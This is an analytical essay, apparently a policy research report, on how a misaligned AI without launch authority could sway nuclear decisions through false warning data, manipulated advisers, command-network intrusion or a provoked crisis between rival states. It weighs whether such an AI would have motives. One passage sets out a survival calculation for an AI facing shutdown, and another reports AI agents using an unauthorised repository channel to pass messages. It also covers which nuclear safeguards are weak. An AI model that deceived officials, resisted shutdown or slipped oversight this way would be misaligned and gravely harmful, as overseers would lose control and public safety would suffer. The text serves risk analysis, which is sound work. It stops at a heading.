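# How a misaligned advanced AI could influence the use of nuclear weapons

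## How nuclear weapons are commanded and what a misaligned AI is

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and networks through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends the order to its forces. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States and Russia, Britain and France, India and Pakistan, and also China, North Korea and Israel. None of them has announced a plan to let an AI order a launch.

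An AI might still affect whether people launch nuclear weapons. Leaders act on warning data, advice and messages that reach them largely through machines. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, could in principle corrupt that data, manipulate officials, break into command networks or provoke two nuclear-armed rivals into a conflict. How plausible these scenarios are depends on how command systems work and what role people have in them. The United States publishes more about its system than any other nuclear-armed state, so it is the natural place to start.

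### From detection to launch in the United States

If a missile were launched from a silo in Russia, US infrared satellites would detect the heat of its rocket motor within minutes of liftoff (Cortino and Murphy, 2026, *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*). Later in the flight, ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain would track the missile and reinforce the satellite data.

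*Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of a 2020 US Department of Defense handbook, divides the handling of these signals into four steps. The first is surveillance, in which sensors detect and report an event. Correlation then combines the sensor reports with intelligence on anything else that looks hostile. At the warning step, automated displays show the event while staff talk to the sensor sites to check that the data are valid. The last step is assessment, which for an attack on North America rests partly on the judgment of one officer, the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defence command.

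Dual phenomenology is a rule for judging how far to believe a warning of nuclear attack. It requires that two kinds of sensor that use different physical principles, typically infrared satellites and radar, both report the attack. A fault that makes a satellite register heat where there is none should not also produce a radar echo. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden et al., 2019), a study that Congress required of the Pentagon, treats dual phenomenology as a condition that any warning must meet. The Department of Defense puts it a little less strictly, saying that two independent sources "help clarify" the situation and give the assessment the highest possible credibility. Analysts also consider world events, since a report of a massive attack deserves more suspicion in a quiet week than in the middle of a war.

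If the warning passes these checks, officers convene an emergency conference by secure voice or video link. Conferences are held at several levels. Chambers and colleagues note that many conferences never involve the president, some because the participants conclude that the warning was false. At the highest level, the president joins the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other commanders, who describe the apparent attack and the possible responses.

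*Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) reported that in practice, notification often failed to reach key advisers in time, both in exercises and in real incidents, including some that involved North Korean missiles. Sometimes none of them joined the call, which left the president alone on the line with the head of Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces.

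The US president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent, an arrangement known as sole authority. According to the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, neither the military nor Congress can overrule such an order. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" and not in the chain of command. Officers have a duty to obey only legal orders, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead to consultation, and perhaps a changed order, more often than to refusal.

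A military aide who stays close to the president carries the "football", a briefcase containing prepared war plans. The president can choose one of these plans or, if time permits, ask Strategic Command for a different one.

The next step is authentication, which means checking, at two points, that a message comes from someone with the right to send it. The president first proves his or her identity to the Pentagon's command centre with a code from a personal card called the "biscuit". The command centre then sends the launch order, and the crews compare a code in the message with one they hold in a safe.

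Blair points out a gap between these two checks. The command centres, not the president, hold the codes that go into the order. A match therefore shows a crew that the message came from a genuine command centre, and the crew assumes that the president authorised it.

Blair estimated that a missile crew would need a little over a minute to complete its checklist, and that as many as 400 land-based missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's order. Submarines would need about 15 minutes. Bombers would need about eight hours to fly from their US bases to the edge of enemy territory. Blair thought that a commander's attempt to cancel an order to the silos would almost certainly come too late.

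### How much time there is to decide

A long-range missile fired from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. One fired from a submarine near the American coast might take half that. If the president wants US missiles to leave before the attack lands, every step from detection to launch must happen within that time.

Published estimates of decision time measure different things, so they differ less than they appear to. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit, once started from a flight time of 30 minutes and subtracted two minutes for launching land-based missiles from their silos or twelve for launching from submarines, which leaves at most 18 to 28 minutes for the warning system and the president combined. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who estimate that the president alone would have less than ten minutes. Blair estimated six minutes or less in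 some high-threat situations, after a briefing that might last only 30 seconds. If an incoming submarine-launched missile has a flight time of 15 minutes, subtracting two minutes for launching the land-based missiles, which are the quickest to launch, leaves 13 minutes for detection, assessment, conference and decision combined.

These deadlines apply only to launch on warning, which means launching after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. A president who is willing to wait has no such deadline, and here the sources disagree. Chambers and colleagues write that a president "can take as much time as he or she needs". They point out that submarines on patrol would survive an attack, and that successive administrations have kept the option of launching on warning but made it policy not to rely on it. They think the pressure to launch quickly would be high only if an enemy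 appeared to be mounting a massive strike on US nuclear forces with a good chance of success, or if the president feared losing the means to give orders.

Blair answered that, in practice, nuclear exercises still pressed the president to authorise retaliation quickly, a habit that insiders call "jamming". He quoted General Lee Butler, a former head of US strategic forces, as saying that the military had never accepted the idea of absorbing a first wave of attacks at the operational level.

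I

t is quite possible for both accounts to be right. The law and the stated policy let a president wait, and the script that officers rehearse may make waiting feel like a failure. Blair wanted to abolish launch on warning, while Chambers and colleagues recommended keeping the ability to launch promptly, so each had a reason to stress one side. (Whether a state should keep the option at all is a separate dispute about nuclear posture.) For judging what false information could do, the main point is that a window of a few minutes exists and that a president might feel bound by it.

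If a conventional war were escalating towards nuclear use, leaders might instead have hours, days or even weeks to decide. They would then rely less on missile warnings and more on intelligence reports, diplomatic messages and advice.

### The decision and the systems that feed it

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) distinguishes command and control, the exercise of authority over nuclear weapons, from NC3, the equipment, communications, procedures and people through which that authority works. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, criticizes the debate about AI for concentrating on the launch decision and neglecting nearly everything around it.

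US doctrine lists five functions:

- situation monitoring, from missile warning to general intelligence about other states' forces;
- planning, which produces the options a president would see;
- decision-making, the review and consultation when leaders consider nuclear use;
- force direction, which turns a decision into orders;
- force management, the everyday work of training, maintenance and deployment.

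Only one of the five is the decision itself, and the rest are spread over a lot of equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) gives an estimate of 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. They include radars, satellites, airborne command posts, undersea cables and ordinary telephone lines, and some of the infrastructure is commercial. Cortino and Murphy describe the whole system as a patchwork that grew over decades without a single coherent design.

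The people who advise a president also receive information from a larger, less clearly defined set of systems outside NC3 that nobody classes as nuclear, including spy satellites, conventional military sensors and software for analysing intelligence. Shanahan warns that leaders may not know when AI in one of these systems has shaped their view of events.

Under the rule that governs US nuclear command, which engineers and officers call "always/never", the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never go off by accident or without presidential authority. The rule covers orders going down the chain of command, not information coming up it. If a president ordered a launch because of a false report, and every code matched and every crew acted correctly, the launch would satisfy both halves of the rule.

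### Other nuclear-armed states

Much less is public about the other systems. In their report on a workshop that compared national arrangements, Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues observed that most researchers in this field work outside the systems they study, and that secrecy limits what they can claim. The broad outlines of these systems are still fairly well established.

Russia resembles the United States most closely. Its president has the authority to order nuclear use, and it has its own warning satellites and radars and keeps land-based missiles ready for prompt launch. It also inherited Perimetr, a semi-automated Soviet system sometimes called the "Dead Hand". Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that once someone had activated Perimetr and certain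 conditions held, it would enable a launch without further action by the leadership. In his account, Soviet leaders built it because they had no clear line of succession and did not trust the military enough to delegate authority in advance. The exact conditions and the system's present state are secret.

China has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first. The top leadership of the Communist Party controls the weapons through its Central Military Commission, but outsiders do not know exactly who must agree to an order. China traditionally kept most warheads apart from their missiles, but more recently it has been building the satellites and radars needed for a faster response.

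Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, and the prime minister decides whether to use them. Each submarine carries a sealed letter with the prime minister's secret instructions for what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. In France, the president makes that decision, and both submarines and aircraft carry the weapons. Because each country keeps a submarine at sea, neither has to launch within minutes to be able to retaliate.

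India and Pakistan each have a formal council. India's is a political body chaired by the prime minister, while Pakistan's includes both military chiefs and civilian ministers. India has a policy of no first use, and Pakistan has made no comparable pledge. Neither country has made public how its council would work in a fast crisis. Because the two countries share a border, missiles would take much less time to fly between them than between Russia and the United States.

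### Misaligned AI and advanced general AI

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. For example, an air force might train an AI to manage aircraft maintenance and reward it for a high reported readiness rate. The system might then edit the maintenance records because it finds that this raises the rate faster than scheduling repairs does. It would not be malfunctioning, and it would be good at the task it learned, which is raising the reported rate, but its users wanted it to keep the aircraft ready to fly.

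This differs from a malfunction, such as a faulty chip scrambling the same records, and from misuse, such as an officer telling the system to falsify them. The difference matters for safeguards because a faulty chip's errors don't depend on who is checking, and many of them will look odd, whereas a capable system that benefits from a higher readiness rate may produce false records that pass inspection, since discovery would bring the rate back down. The system doesn't have to be conscious or bear anyone ill will to do this.

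Advanced general AI means an AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive tasks, including planning, persuasion and computer security. For example, a single system might plan the route of a relief convoy, persuade a reluctant supplier to lend the trucks and find a security flaw in the dispatch software, each as well as a good specialist. A program that can only sort radar tracks into missiles and non-missiles would not qualify, even if it did that better than any human.

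Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also writing for the Federation of American Scientists, draws a similar line between narrow AI, which carries out well-defined tasks, and general-purpose AI. The second category ranges from systems capable of open-ended reasoning to a hypothetical system that far exceeds human intelligence in every field. A system's abilities need not all improve at the same rate. Several participants at the February 2026 roundtable for which Panda wrote called AI models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others.

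Misalignment and generality are separate properties, so an advanced general AI could be well aligned. A narrow system can be misaligned, but it can do harm only through the one task it performs. For example, a misaligned track-sorting program might hide real missiles or report false ones, but it could not telephone an adviser. A misaligned general AI could act through many tasks, so it is reasonable to consider several routes to nuclear use at once.

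### AI in nuclear-related systems in 2026

Public accounts seem to contradict each other about how much AI is already in nuclear systems. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures, though he thought its use in neighbouring systems was almost certain. Six months later, the Federation of American Scientists reported that participants in its roundtable thought AI was already part of some NC3 components.

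People may disagree about whether AI is already part of nuclear planning partly because some count target intelligence and others mean only the formal command system. Long gives the example of satellite images. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses machine learning for much of the initial processing because there are too many images for people to examine unaided, and much US targeting, both nuclear and non-nuclear, is based on those images.

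Missile warning presents a similar difficulty, because it has long been heavily automated and not all automation is AI. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the existing systems as semi-automated, with human operators who interpret the data and assess the threat. It also describes machine-learning software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile, and is meant to reduce false tracks.

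*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reported on a more ambitious project in September 2026. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military, was asking companies for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". The software would combine satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, live video and classified intelligence reports, look for patterns that human analysts could not find, and issue alerts, each with a confidence score. It should display results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two.

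Under the request, the alerts should support processes in which an analyst takes part in each step, processes that a person only supervises, and fully automated ones. The software should also pass data directly to other machines to drive automated command-and-control processes.

Peck describes a request for missile-defence proposals, not a working system, and he does not connect it to nuclear command. But Chambers and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the United States was integrating missile-defence sensors into NC3, so software built to help aim interceptors could come to process data that nuclear warning also depends on. There is no public information on whether the software's alerts would reach the officers who assess a nuclear attack. Interest in the approach goes well beyond one office. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior US military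 leaders see a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield.

AI has advanced further in conventional operations. Agahi notes that during the 2026 war against Iran the US military used it to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets, which made targeting much faster. Federal agencies have also been piloting generative AI. Shanahan considers these tools a more immediate risk than their distance from nuclear weapons suggests, because an AI-written summary produced for another purpose can end up in an assessment that later informs nuclear planning, without a label showing its source.

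The United States, Britain, France and China have all made some form of public commitment to human control over nuclear use. General Anthony Cotton, when he led US Strategic Command, said that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop. These commitments still allow many other uses of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on the issue at the White House, said on ChinaTalk's podcast *Nukes and AI* that it was "profoundly wrong" to read the American position as a ban on AI in NC3. He expects AI to bring large benefits for early warning and detection, but would reserve the decision to use the weapons for the president.

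There is hardly anything comparable for the other nuclear-armed states. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the US National Security Council, said on the same programme that how each country is bringing AI into its military is "obviously a well-kept secret".

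## Influence over nuclear use without authority to launch

Under public commitments to human control, only a person may order the use of nuclear weapons, but an AI could still influence what that person believes when giving the order.

### What counts as influence

Launch authority is the recognised right to order the use of nuclear weapons. An actor without that authority has influence if it affects whether anyone uses them. An adviser who talks a president out of a strike has influence, and so does a foreign spy whose forged document leads to one.

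Influence can run in either direction. An AI that hid a real attack from a leader who would have retaliated would have affected nuclear use just as much as an AI that invented an attack. Nor does the actor's goal have to involve nuclear weapons. Panda (2026), in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, imagines an AI that earns the money for its own computing power and so needs no human owner to keep it running. If two nuclear-armed states were competing to regulate the computers it ran on, a crisis between them might serve its purposes. A nuclear war would then be a side effect of a goal about computers. (Whether a misaligned AI would have reason to act like this is a separate question.)

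An AI has influence in this sense only if its actions affect the use of nuclear weapons. Falsifying maintenance records at a bomber base, for example, counts only if the false records change what someone does with the bombers, such as by convincing a leader that the bombers would not survive if the leader waited to use them.

### Delegation, honest error and misuse

People who write about AI and nuclear weapons also worry that a state could let a machine launch them, that a narrow AI could make an accidental error, and that people could use AI as a weapon. These dangers call for different safeguards, so it helps to distinguish each from a misaligned AI's influence.

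Delegation means that a state gives a machine the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Suppose an AI ranks strike options for a president who has four minutes to choose and has picked the top option in every exercise so far. The AI has influence but no authority, because only the president is entitled to give the order. Even if the president chooses by reflex, nothing launches unless the president acts. If the missiles instead launched after four minutes unless the president objected, the state would have delegated the launch, because the machine could proceed without an order. A ban on delegation would forbid the second arrangement but not the first.

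Suppose two warning systems each report five incoming missiles when there are none. The first has mistaken sunlight on clouds for rocket exhaust, much as a Soviet system did in 1983. The second has classified the image correctly but reports missiles anyway, because a false alarm serves a goal it acquired in training. The officer on duty sees the same alert in both cases. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, worries that operators may lack both the time and the information to challenge a wrong output, and this concern applies equally to both systems. Only the second system exerts influence, though, and the difference matters to the engineers who investigate afterwards. If they replay the sensor data, the first system will probably fail again. The second may pass every replay and report falsely only when a false report would have an effect.

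An AI system's error can be dangerous even if the system has no harmful goal. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current systems could set off a nuclear war by amplifying people's blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military falsely stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a large language model to produce the report, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force.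 Mehta (2026), in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*, reported that officials discovered the mistake shortly before the planned operation.

Although a language model is not a narrow AI, the incident is still a case of honest error, because these accounts describe a mistake rather than a scheme. Biddle takes it as a reason to worry less about machines with bad intentions and more about the Department of Defense. That may be the right priority for today's systems. But the incident is also evidence about misaligned AI, because a false statement with no authority behind it brought two nuclear powers most of the way to a confrontation.

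The last distinction is between a misaligned AI and people who use AI as a weapon. Herbert Lin (2025), in *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, lists research themes that sort the dangers by whether one's own state, an ally or an adversary is using the AI, as is typical of the field. An adversary might use AI to interfere with command systems, feed disinformation to decision-makers or make nuclear forces easier to destroy. None of the themes covers an AI that pursues a goal of its own.

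Misuse by people and influence by a misaligned AI can be hard to separate in practice. Suppose that an intelligence service tells an AI agent to make a rival's radar officers doubt their equipment. The agent does so, but it also forges an alert of an incoming attack, which the service never asked for and would have forbidden. Spreading doubt is misuse by people, while the forged alert is a misaligned AI's influence, because the people in charge would reject it if they knew about it. The rival has no way to apply that test. Panda points out that a frightened government that detected such an agent during a crisis might well conclude that its adversary was controlling it.

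### The argument premise by premise

The case for taking influence seriously has four premises:

1. Leaders decide whether to use nuclear weapons on the basis of the information and advice that reach them.
2. Actors without launch authority can shape that information and advice.
3. A sufficiently capable AI could do the same.
4. Existing safeguards protect the launch order better than they protect the information and advice behind it.

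The conclusion is that denying an AI launch authority does not remove its influence over nuclear use.

The first three premises are enough to show that influence is possible. The fourth is a response to the objection that existing checks would stop it. Even if all four are true, the conclusion is modest. An AI that could insert one misleading footnote into an intelligence report would satisfy the first three premises, but this would cause little concern. The argument becomes important only if the influence could be large enough to change a decision about nuclear weapons, and most of the disagreement is about whether it could.

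Few people dispute that leaders depend on the information they receive. But leaders also bring their own convictions, and a president who distrusts all early warnings would be hard to rush into action with a false one. The best evidence for both points comes from the Cold War false alarms, in which false reports reached people who had to act on them, and some of those people refused to believe what they saw.

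There is also good evidence that actors without authority can shape the information leaders receive. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, interviewed 32 specialists for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Several feared that attackers could target everything a president sees and hears, leading to "good decisions based on bad information". One gave the example of a briefing paper. If a language model can instantly produce a detailed and polished briefing, a president may assume that experienced staff have already weighed its contents. The Chinese ship incident shows that the danger is real at a lower level, but people caught the mistake, and intercepting a ship is much less serious than a nuclear strike. Experiments on persuasion and on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, bear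 on how much further such an error could go.

The premise about AI capability is the most uncertain, and the evidence on it is changing fastest. Biddle recounts that in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their software had unexpectedly broken into other companies' networks during internal testing. This supports the premise, although the software broke into company networks, not military command systems. The word "sufficiently" also makes the premise almost impossible to deny, so it is more useful to ask how much ability each kind of influence would take. Getting a false report past one tired analyst takes far less ability than producing a launch order that a missile crew would accept as genuine. Useful evidence would therefore show how well AI systems persuade informed people, how far they get into well-defended networks, and how well isolated the most important networks are.

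Safeguards may protect the launch order better than the information behind it. The codes and the "always/never" rule concern the order, as does most of the public debate. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable identified eight areas where AI could enter the nuclear enterprise, from weapons research to maintenance. Automated launch authority appears only as the extreme end of one of them. The participants also thought that AI in decision support could present extreme risks, even though a human would still decide. The New Republic argues that assurances of a "human in the loop" have drawn attention away from AI in "left of launch" operations, which are attempts to stop an enemy's missiles before they take off.

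Security clearances and reliability programmes screen out staff who have poor judgment or might be open to blackmail. Shaw and colleagues observe that this approach treats a person's weaknesses as independent of anything an adversary does. Screening works less well if someone can study thousands of screened employees through their data and tailor messages to each of them.

Still, the inputs have considerable protection, since officers cross-check a warning before they act on it. A panellist at the roundtable argued that diplomacy and other human channels restrain escalation partly because they take time. These checks would offer less protection against a misaligned AI if a single act could defeat several of them at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

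AI could also strengthen the checks. Messmer thinks leaders could have more time to decide if software recognised patterns faster than people do, and Shaw and colleagues list greater confidence in warning among the opportunities AI offers. But these benefits depend on the software being aligned, because a system that officers trust to clean up their picture of the sky is also well placed to falsify it.

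### Four pathways

Concern about computers in nuclear command is much older than today's AI. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, trace it back to the 1980s, when the American computer scientist Alan Borning questioned whether such systems could do what their designers intended. Their chapter set out six ways in which military AI might raise the risk of nuclear war:

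- a state automates nuclear decisions;
- AI speeds up conflict and leaves people less time;
- AI in surrounding systems, such as power grids, affects nuclear command indirectly;
- AI-made disinformation misleads decision-makers;
- attackers use AI to break into nuclear command networks;
- AI helps a state find its rival's hidden weapons, which makes a first strike more tempting.

Maas and colleagues also distinguished three kinds of unintentional escalation. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts on false information. In catalytic escalation, a third party's malicious acts provoke two others into fighting. In accidental escalation, human and machine failures combine to cause nuclear use without anyone making a deliberate, informed decision.

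The chapter chose to focus on military systems of its day and the near future, and set aside artificial general intelligence. In its scenarios, AI is therefore a tool, a faulty component or a source of pressure, and the hostile plans belong to states and people. Several of the routes would still exist if the AI itself were pursuing a goal. Panda made this argument about catalytic war in September 2026. Nearly all the literature he knew assumed that the third party was a state or a group of people, but he suggested that it could be an AI agent, which might never interact with a nuclear system.

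This section assumes the AI has no launch authority, so it excludes delegation. Time pressure and fear of a first strike are conditions that make any deception more dangerous, not separate routes to influence. The remaining routes fall into four groups.

| Pathway | What the AI alters | Whom it deceives | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Sensor data, or the software that interprets them | The officers who assess an attack and, through them, the leader | A place in the warning system or in the software that feeds it |
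| People | Advice, briefings and personal messages | The leader, advisers or their staff | A channel that the person reads or trusts, perhaps an ordinary phone |
| Networks | Orders, status reports or the links that carry them | Crews, commanders or a leader who has lost contact with them | Entry to command networks, past any air gap |
| Rival states | Events and evidence outside the nuclear system | Two governments, each about the other | None to nuclear systems; money, online accounts and public networks may be enough |

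An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and less trusted networks. It most directly hinders the network pathway and does almost nothing to hinder the rival-state pathway. Pathways that need less access tend to leave more human judgment between the AI's act and a nuclear launch. An agent could stir up a border clash without a military password, but a series of leaders and officers would then have to make bad decisions before anyone used a nuclear weapon.

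The pathways can also reinforce one another. For example, a false missile warning is easier to believe during a crisis, whether or not the AI started that crisis.

A misaligned AI might influence nuclear use long before a crisis. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the London defence institute RUSI, describes AI simulations that run a conflict hundreds of times to see when nuclear use becomes thinkable. First use tended to appear when a side was about to lose a regional conventional war, well before its survival as a state was in doubt. If planners came to rely on simulations like these and a misaligned AI skewed the results, the planners might enter a crisis years later with a false idea of when a rival would use nuclear weapons. This is speculative, but it belongs to the people pathway, as a forged phone call does.

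### Why refusing to delegate is not enough

In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Peter W. Singer, an American writer on war and technology, argues in detail against worrying about AI launch decisions. He was responding partly to a King's College London study in which language models, placed in charge of states in simulated crises, resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time. He objects that no government will put a model in that position.

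Some of his reasons are technical. A state could trust an AI with nuclear decisions only if opponents could not steer it by manipulating its input data, and that robustness has proved very hard to achieve. There is also no training data from nuclear wars. Other reasons are legal. A section of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the principle in 2024.

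Singer puts most weight on politics, since laws can change. He argues that elected leaders would not give away the most important decision of their lives, that voters would punish them for trying, and that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power. He notes that in China, launch authority belongs to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party. He also doubts that leaders would follow an AI's advice against their own judgment.

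He also thinks armed forces have little use for AI at the moment of launch. They want it for finding and striking moving targets repeatedly, as in the 2026 war with Iran, whereas nuclear plans mostly concern large targets chosen in advance. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved using AI for nuclear decisions.

*Automating Nuclear Threats in the Age of AI* (Schwartz, Horowitz and Panda, 2026) discusses a serious counterargument that Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz had made in War on the Rocks. A leader who threatens nuclear war may not be believed, because carrying out the threat could be suicidal. Handing the launch to a computer makes the threat more credible because the leader can no longer back down. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge the substantial risk that such a system would malfunction. The Soviet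 Union also saw reasons to automate part of the launch process, in its Perimetr system. Singer's prediction looks strongest for states that are confident of surviving a first strike, and weaker for a regime that expects an attack to kill its leaders. Still, no state is known to be planning full delegation, and Singer is probably right that most would refuse.

Singer's essay argues that AI is already making it more likely that people will start a nuclear war. It fuels an arms race in which each side fears falling behind permanently. It helps to guide manoeuvring weapons that, by his estimate, could cut the time available for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. It also adds to misperception. Singer reports that AI-generated fakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to such images and spread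 them online.

Singer writes about people who use AI and people who misunderstand it. He doesn't argue that a misaligned AI would do any of this, and he dismisses stories of AI in control of nuclear weapons as cinema. But he accepts that leaders act on what they are shown and that outsiders can falsify it, which are the first two premises of the argument about influence. His technical objection to delegation also supports that argument. If a machine is unfit to decide on nuclear war because an opponent could manipulate its inputs, a president who relies on the same sensors and reports has some of the same weakness.

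## Whether a misaligned AI would have reason to affect nuclear use

A misaligned AI that could influence nuclear use might have no reason to do so. The strongest reason to doubt that it would try is that nuclear war would destroy most of the infrastructure an AI runs on.

### The infrastructure objection

Advanced AI systems run on chips in large data centres. The chips wear out, and only a few factories can make the best ones, using machines and materials from many countries. People keep the power stations running, repair power lines and replace failed parts. A large nuclear war would destroy much of this infrastructure and leave the rest without electricity, spares or staff. An AI with almost any long-term goal, from making money to proving theorems, would lose the means of pursuing it.

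The objection implies that most misaligned AIs would have a reason to prevent nuclear war. Even an AI with an absurd goal, such as maximising the number of accounts on an unused website, needs working computers, which a nuclear war could destroy.

An AI that depends on data centres and chip factories would have a strong reason not to start a full-scale nuclear war deliberately. This reason is weaker for smaller events, because nearly all the world's data centres would keep running if a state used one nuclear weapon at sea, or if a crisis ended before anyone used one. It also applies only if the AI's goal extends past the war. An AI pursuing a high score on a task that ends tonight would lose nothing if the chip factories were destroyed next month.

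It also assumes that an AI will recognise what it depends on and take care of it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI were using an internal software repository to pass messages to one another, which nobody had authorised. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that their heavy use of the repository caused an outage on 4 July. The outage led to a security investigation, and two days later OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the repository, which erased the messages. A repository outage is very different from a nuclear war, but in this case AI agents did damage something they relied on.

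Finally, the objection assumes that the AI would otherwise survive. Suppose an AI expects its developers to shut it down with probability *s* if there is no international crisis and with a lower probability *c* if there is one. Suppose also that the crisis has a probability *w* of ending in a war that destroys the AI's hardware. The AI's chance of survival is then 1 − *s* without the crisis and (1 − *w*)(1 − *c*) with it.

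An example with invented numbers, where *w* is 10%, shows how much depends on *s*. If the AI is unlikely to be shut down, with *s* at 5% and *c* at 1%, the crisis lowers its chance of survival from 95% to about 89%. If it is nearly certain to be shut down, with *s* at 90% and *c* at 50%, the crisis raises its chance of survival from 10% to 45%. Fear of losing its infrastructure would therefore restrain an AI that expects to survive much more than one that expects to be shut down.

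This calculation leaves out the AI's other options. An AI skilled enough to stir up a crisis between two states could probably also copy itself to rented computers or persuade its developers that nothing was wrong, with almost no risk of destroying the power grid. Even a cornered AI would usually have a better option than nuclear brinkmanship.

### What an AI might gain from nuclear risk

An AI could still raise the risk of nuclear war without aiming at war. It might use a crisis as a distraction. Suppose investigators find signs that a model has copied itself to servers abroad and ask their government to help trace it. If two nuclear-armed states start moving forces that week, the officials who would have dealt with the request will be busy with the crisis. A crisis might also push armed forces to adopt AI tools faster and check them less.

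Distracting governments is a possible but weak motive for a misaligned AI to cause a nuclear crisis. Governments in a crisis also become suspicious of their own networks. They may cut foreign connections, restrict access and search for intruders, all of which would be bad for an AI in hiding. A financial scandal or a long power cut would occupy officials too, at much less risk to the AI.

Nuclear coercion would be hard for an AI because a threat works only if the target hears it, believes it and expects that giving in will end the danger. An AI without launch authority could not credibly threaten a launch. At most, it could claim to have compromised a warning system or threaten to make an existing crisis worse. Either threat would alert governments to a hostile AI and give them an urgent reason to find its hardware. If the AI needed their power stations, carrying out the threat could also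 destroy it, which is the credibility problem that Schwartz and Horowitz described for human leaders. A threat to disable a payments network would be easier for the AI to carry out and survive.

A more persuasive motive is to prevent states from cooperating to shut the AI down. One government can switch off an AI that runs only on its own territory. If copies run in the United States, China and a dozen other countries, all of those governments must act, because any surviving copy could spread again. They would need inspections, shared intelligence and some confidence that no rival was secretly keeping a copy. Distrust between nuclear powers would obstruct all of this, and an AI might add to it by manufacturing a crisis between them. In Panda's scenario, a self-supporting AI has this motive.

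In that scenario the AI benefits from lasting hostility but would lose from a war, so it has a reason to keep the rivalry below the point at which anyone launches missiles. It could misjudge where that point lies. It could also be discovered, and proof that it had set two governments against each other would give both a strong reason to work together against it. Nuclear rivals already distrust each other, so an AI that feared their cooperation might do better not to interfere.

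An AI could also raise nuclear risk as a side effect of pursuing an unrelated goal. A trading agent that profits from sharp moves in the oil price might learn to cause them by spreading rumours of a naval clash. A system that drafts threat assessments might exaggerate because readers rate alarming reports more highly.

The infrastructure objection has little force against the side-effect motive, because the system never weighs the war against what it would lose. A more capable system might foresee the danger and avoid it to protect itself. This motive is therefore unusual among the four, since it doesn't require great strategic skill and might be more likely in a system that is bad at predicting consequences. But a side effect as small as a rumour that moves the oil price for an afternoon will not normally bring two states close to nuclear use, so the AI would have to do its damage when they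 were already close to it.

### An AI that no longer needed human industry

These motives all look different for an AI that could maintain itself, with control of its own mines, power plants, chip factories and repair robots. No such AI exists, and it is hard to see how anyone could build that infrastructure quickly or unnoticed.

A collapse of the human economy would no longer be fatal to an AI of this kind. The AI's threats would be more believable because it could survive carrying them out. It would also gain less from distracting officials or dividing governments if they could no longer switch it off by cutting the power.

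Nuclear war would still be dangerous to a self-sufficient AI. Blast, fire and electromagnetic pulses would damage its factories, and nuclear missiles would be among the few weapons people could use to destroy a large, well-defended industrial site. Such an AI might therefore have more reason to stop people from launching than to make them launch. Interfering with launches could also be dangerous if a state discovered in a crisis that something had disabled part of its deterrent.

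An AI could be more or less dependent on people. One with a store of spare chips and a few sites with their own power supply might last several years after a war, but it could not replace its hardware indefinitely. The infrastructure objection holds almost completely today, but each advance in automated industry slightly weakens it, and there may be no obvious moment at which it stops holding.

### RAND's study of extinction

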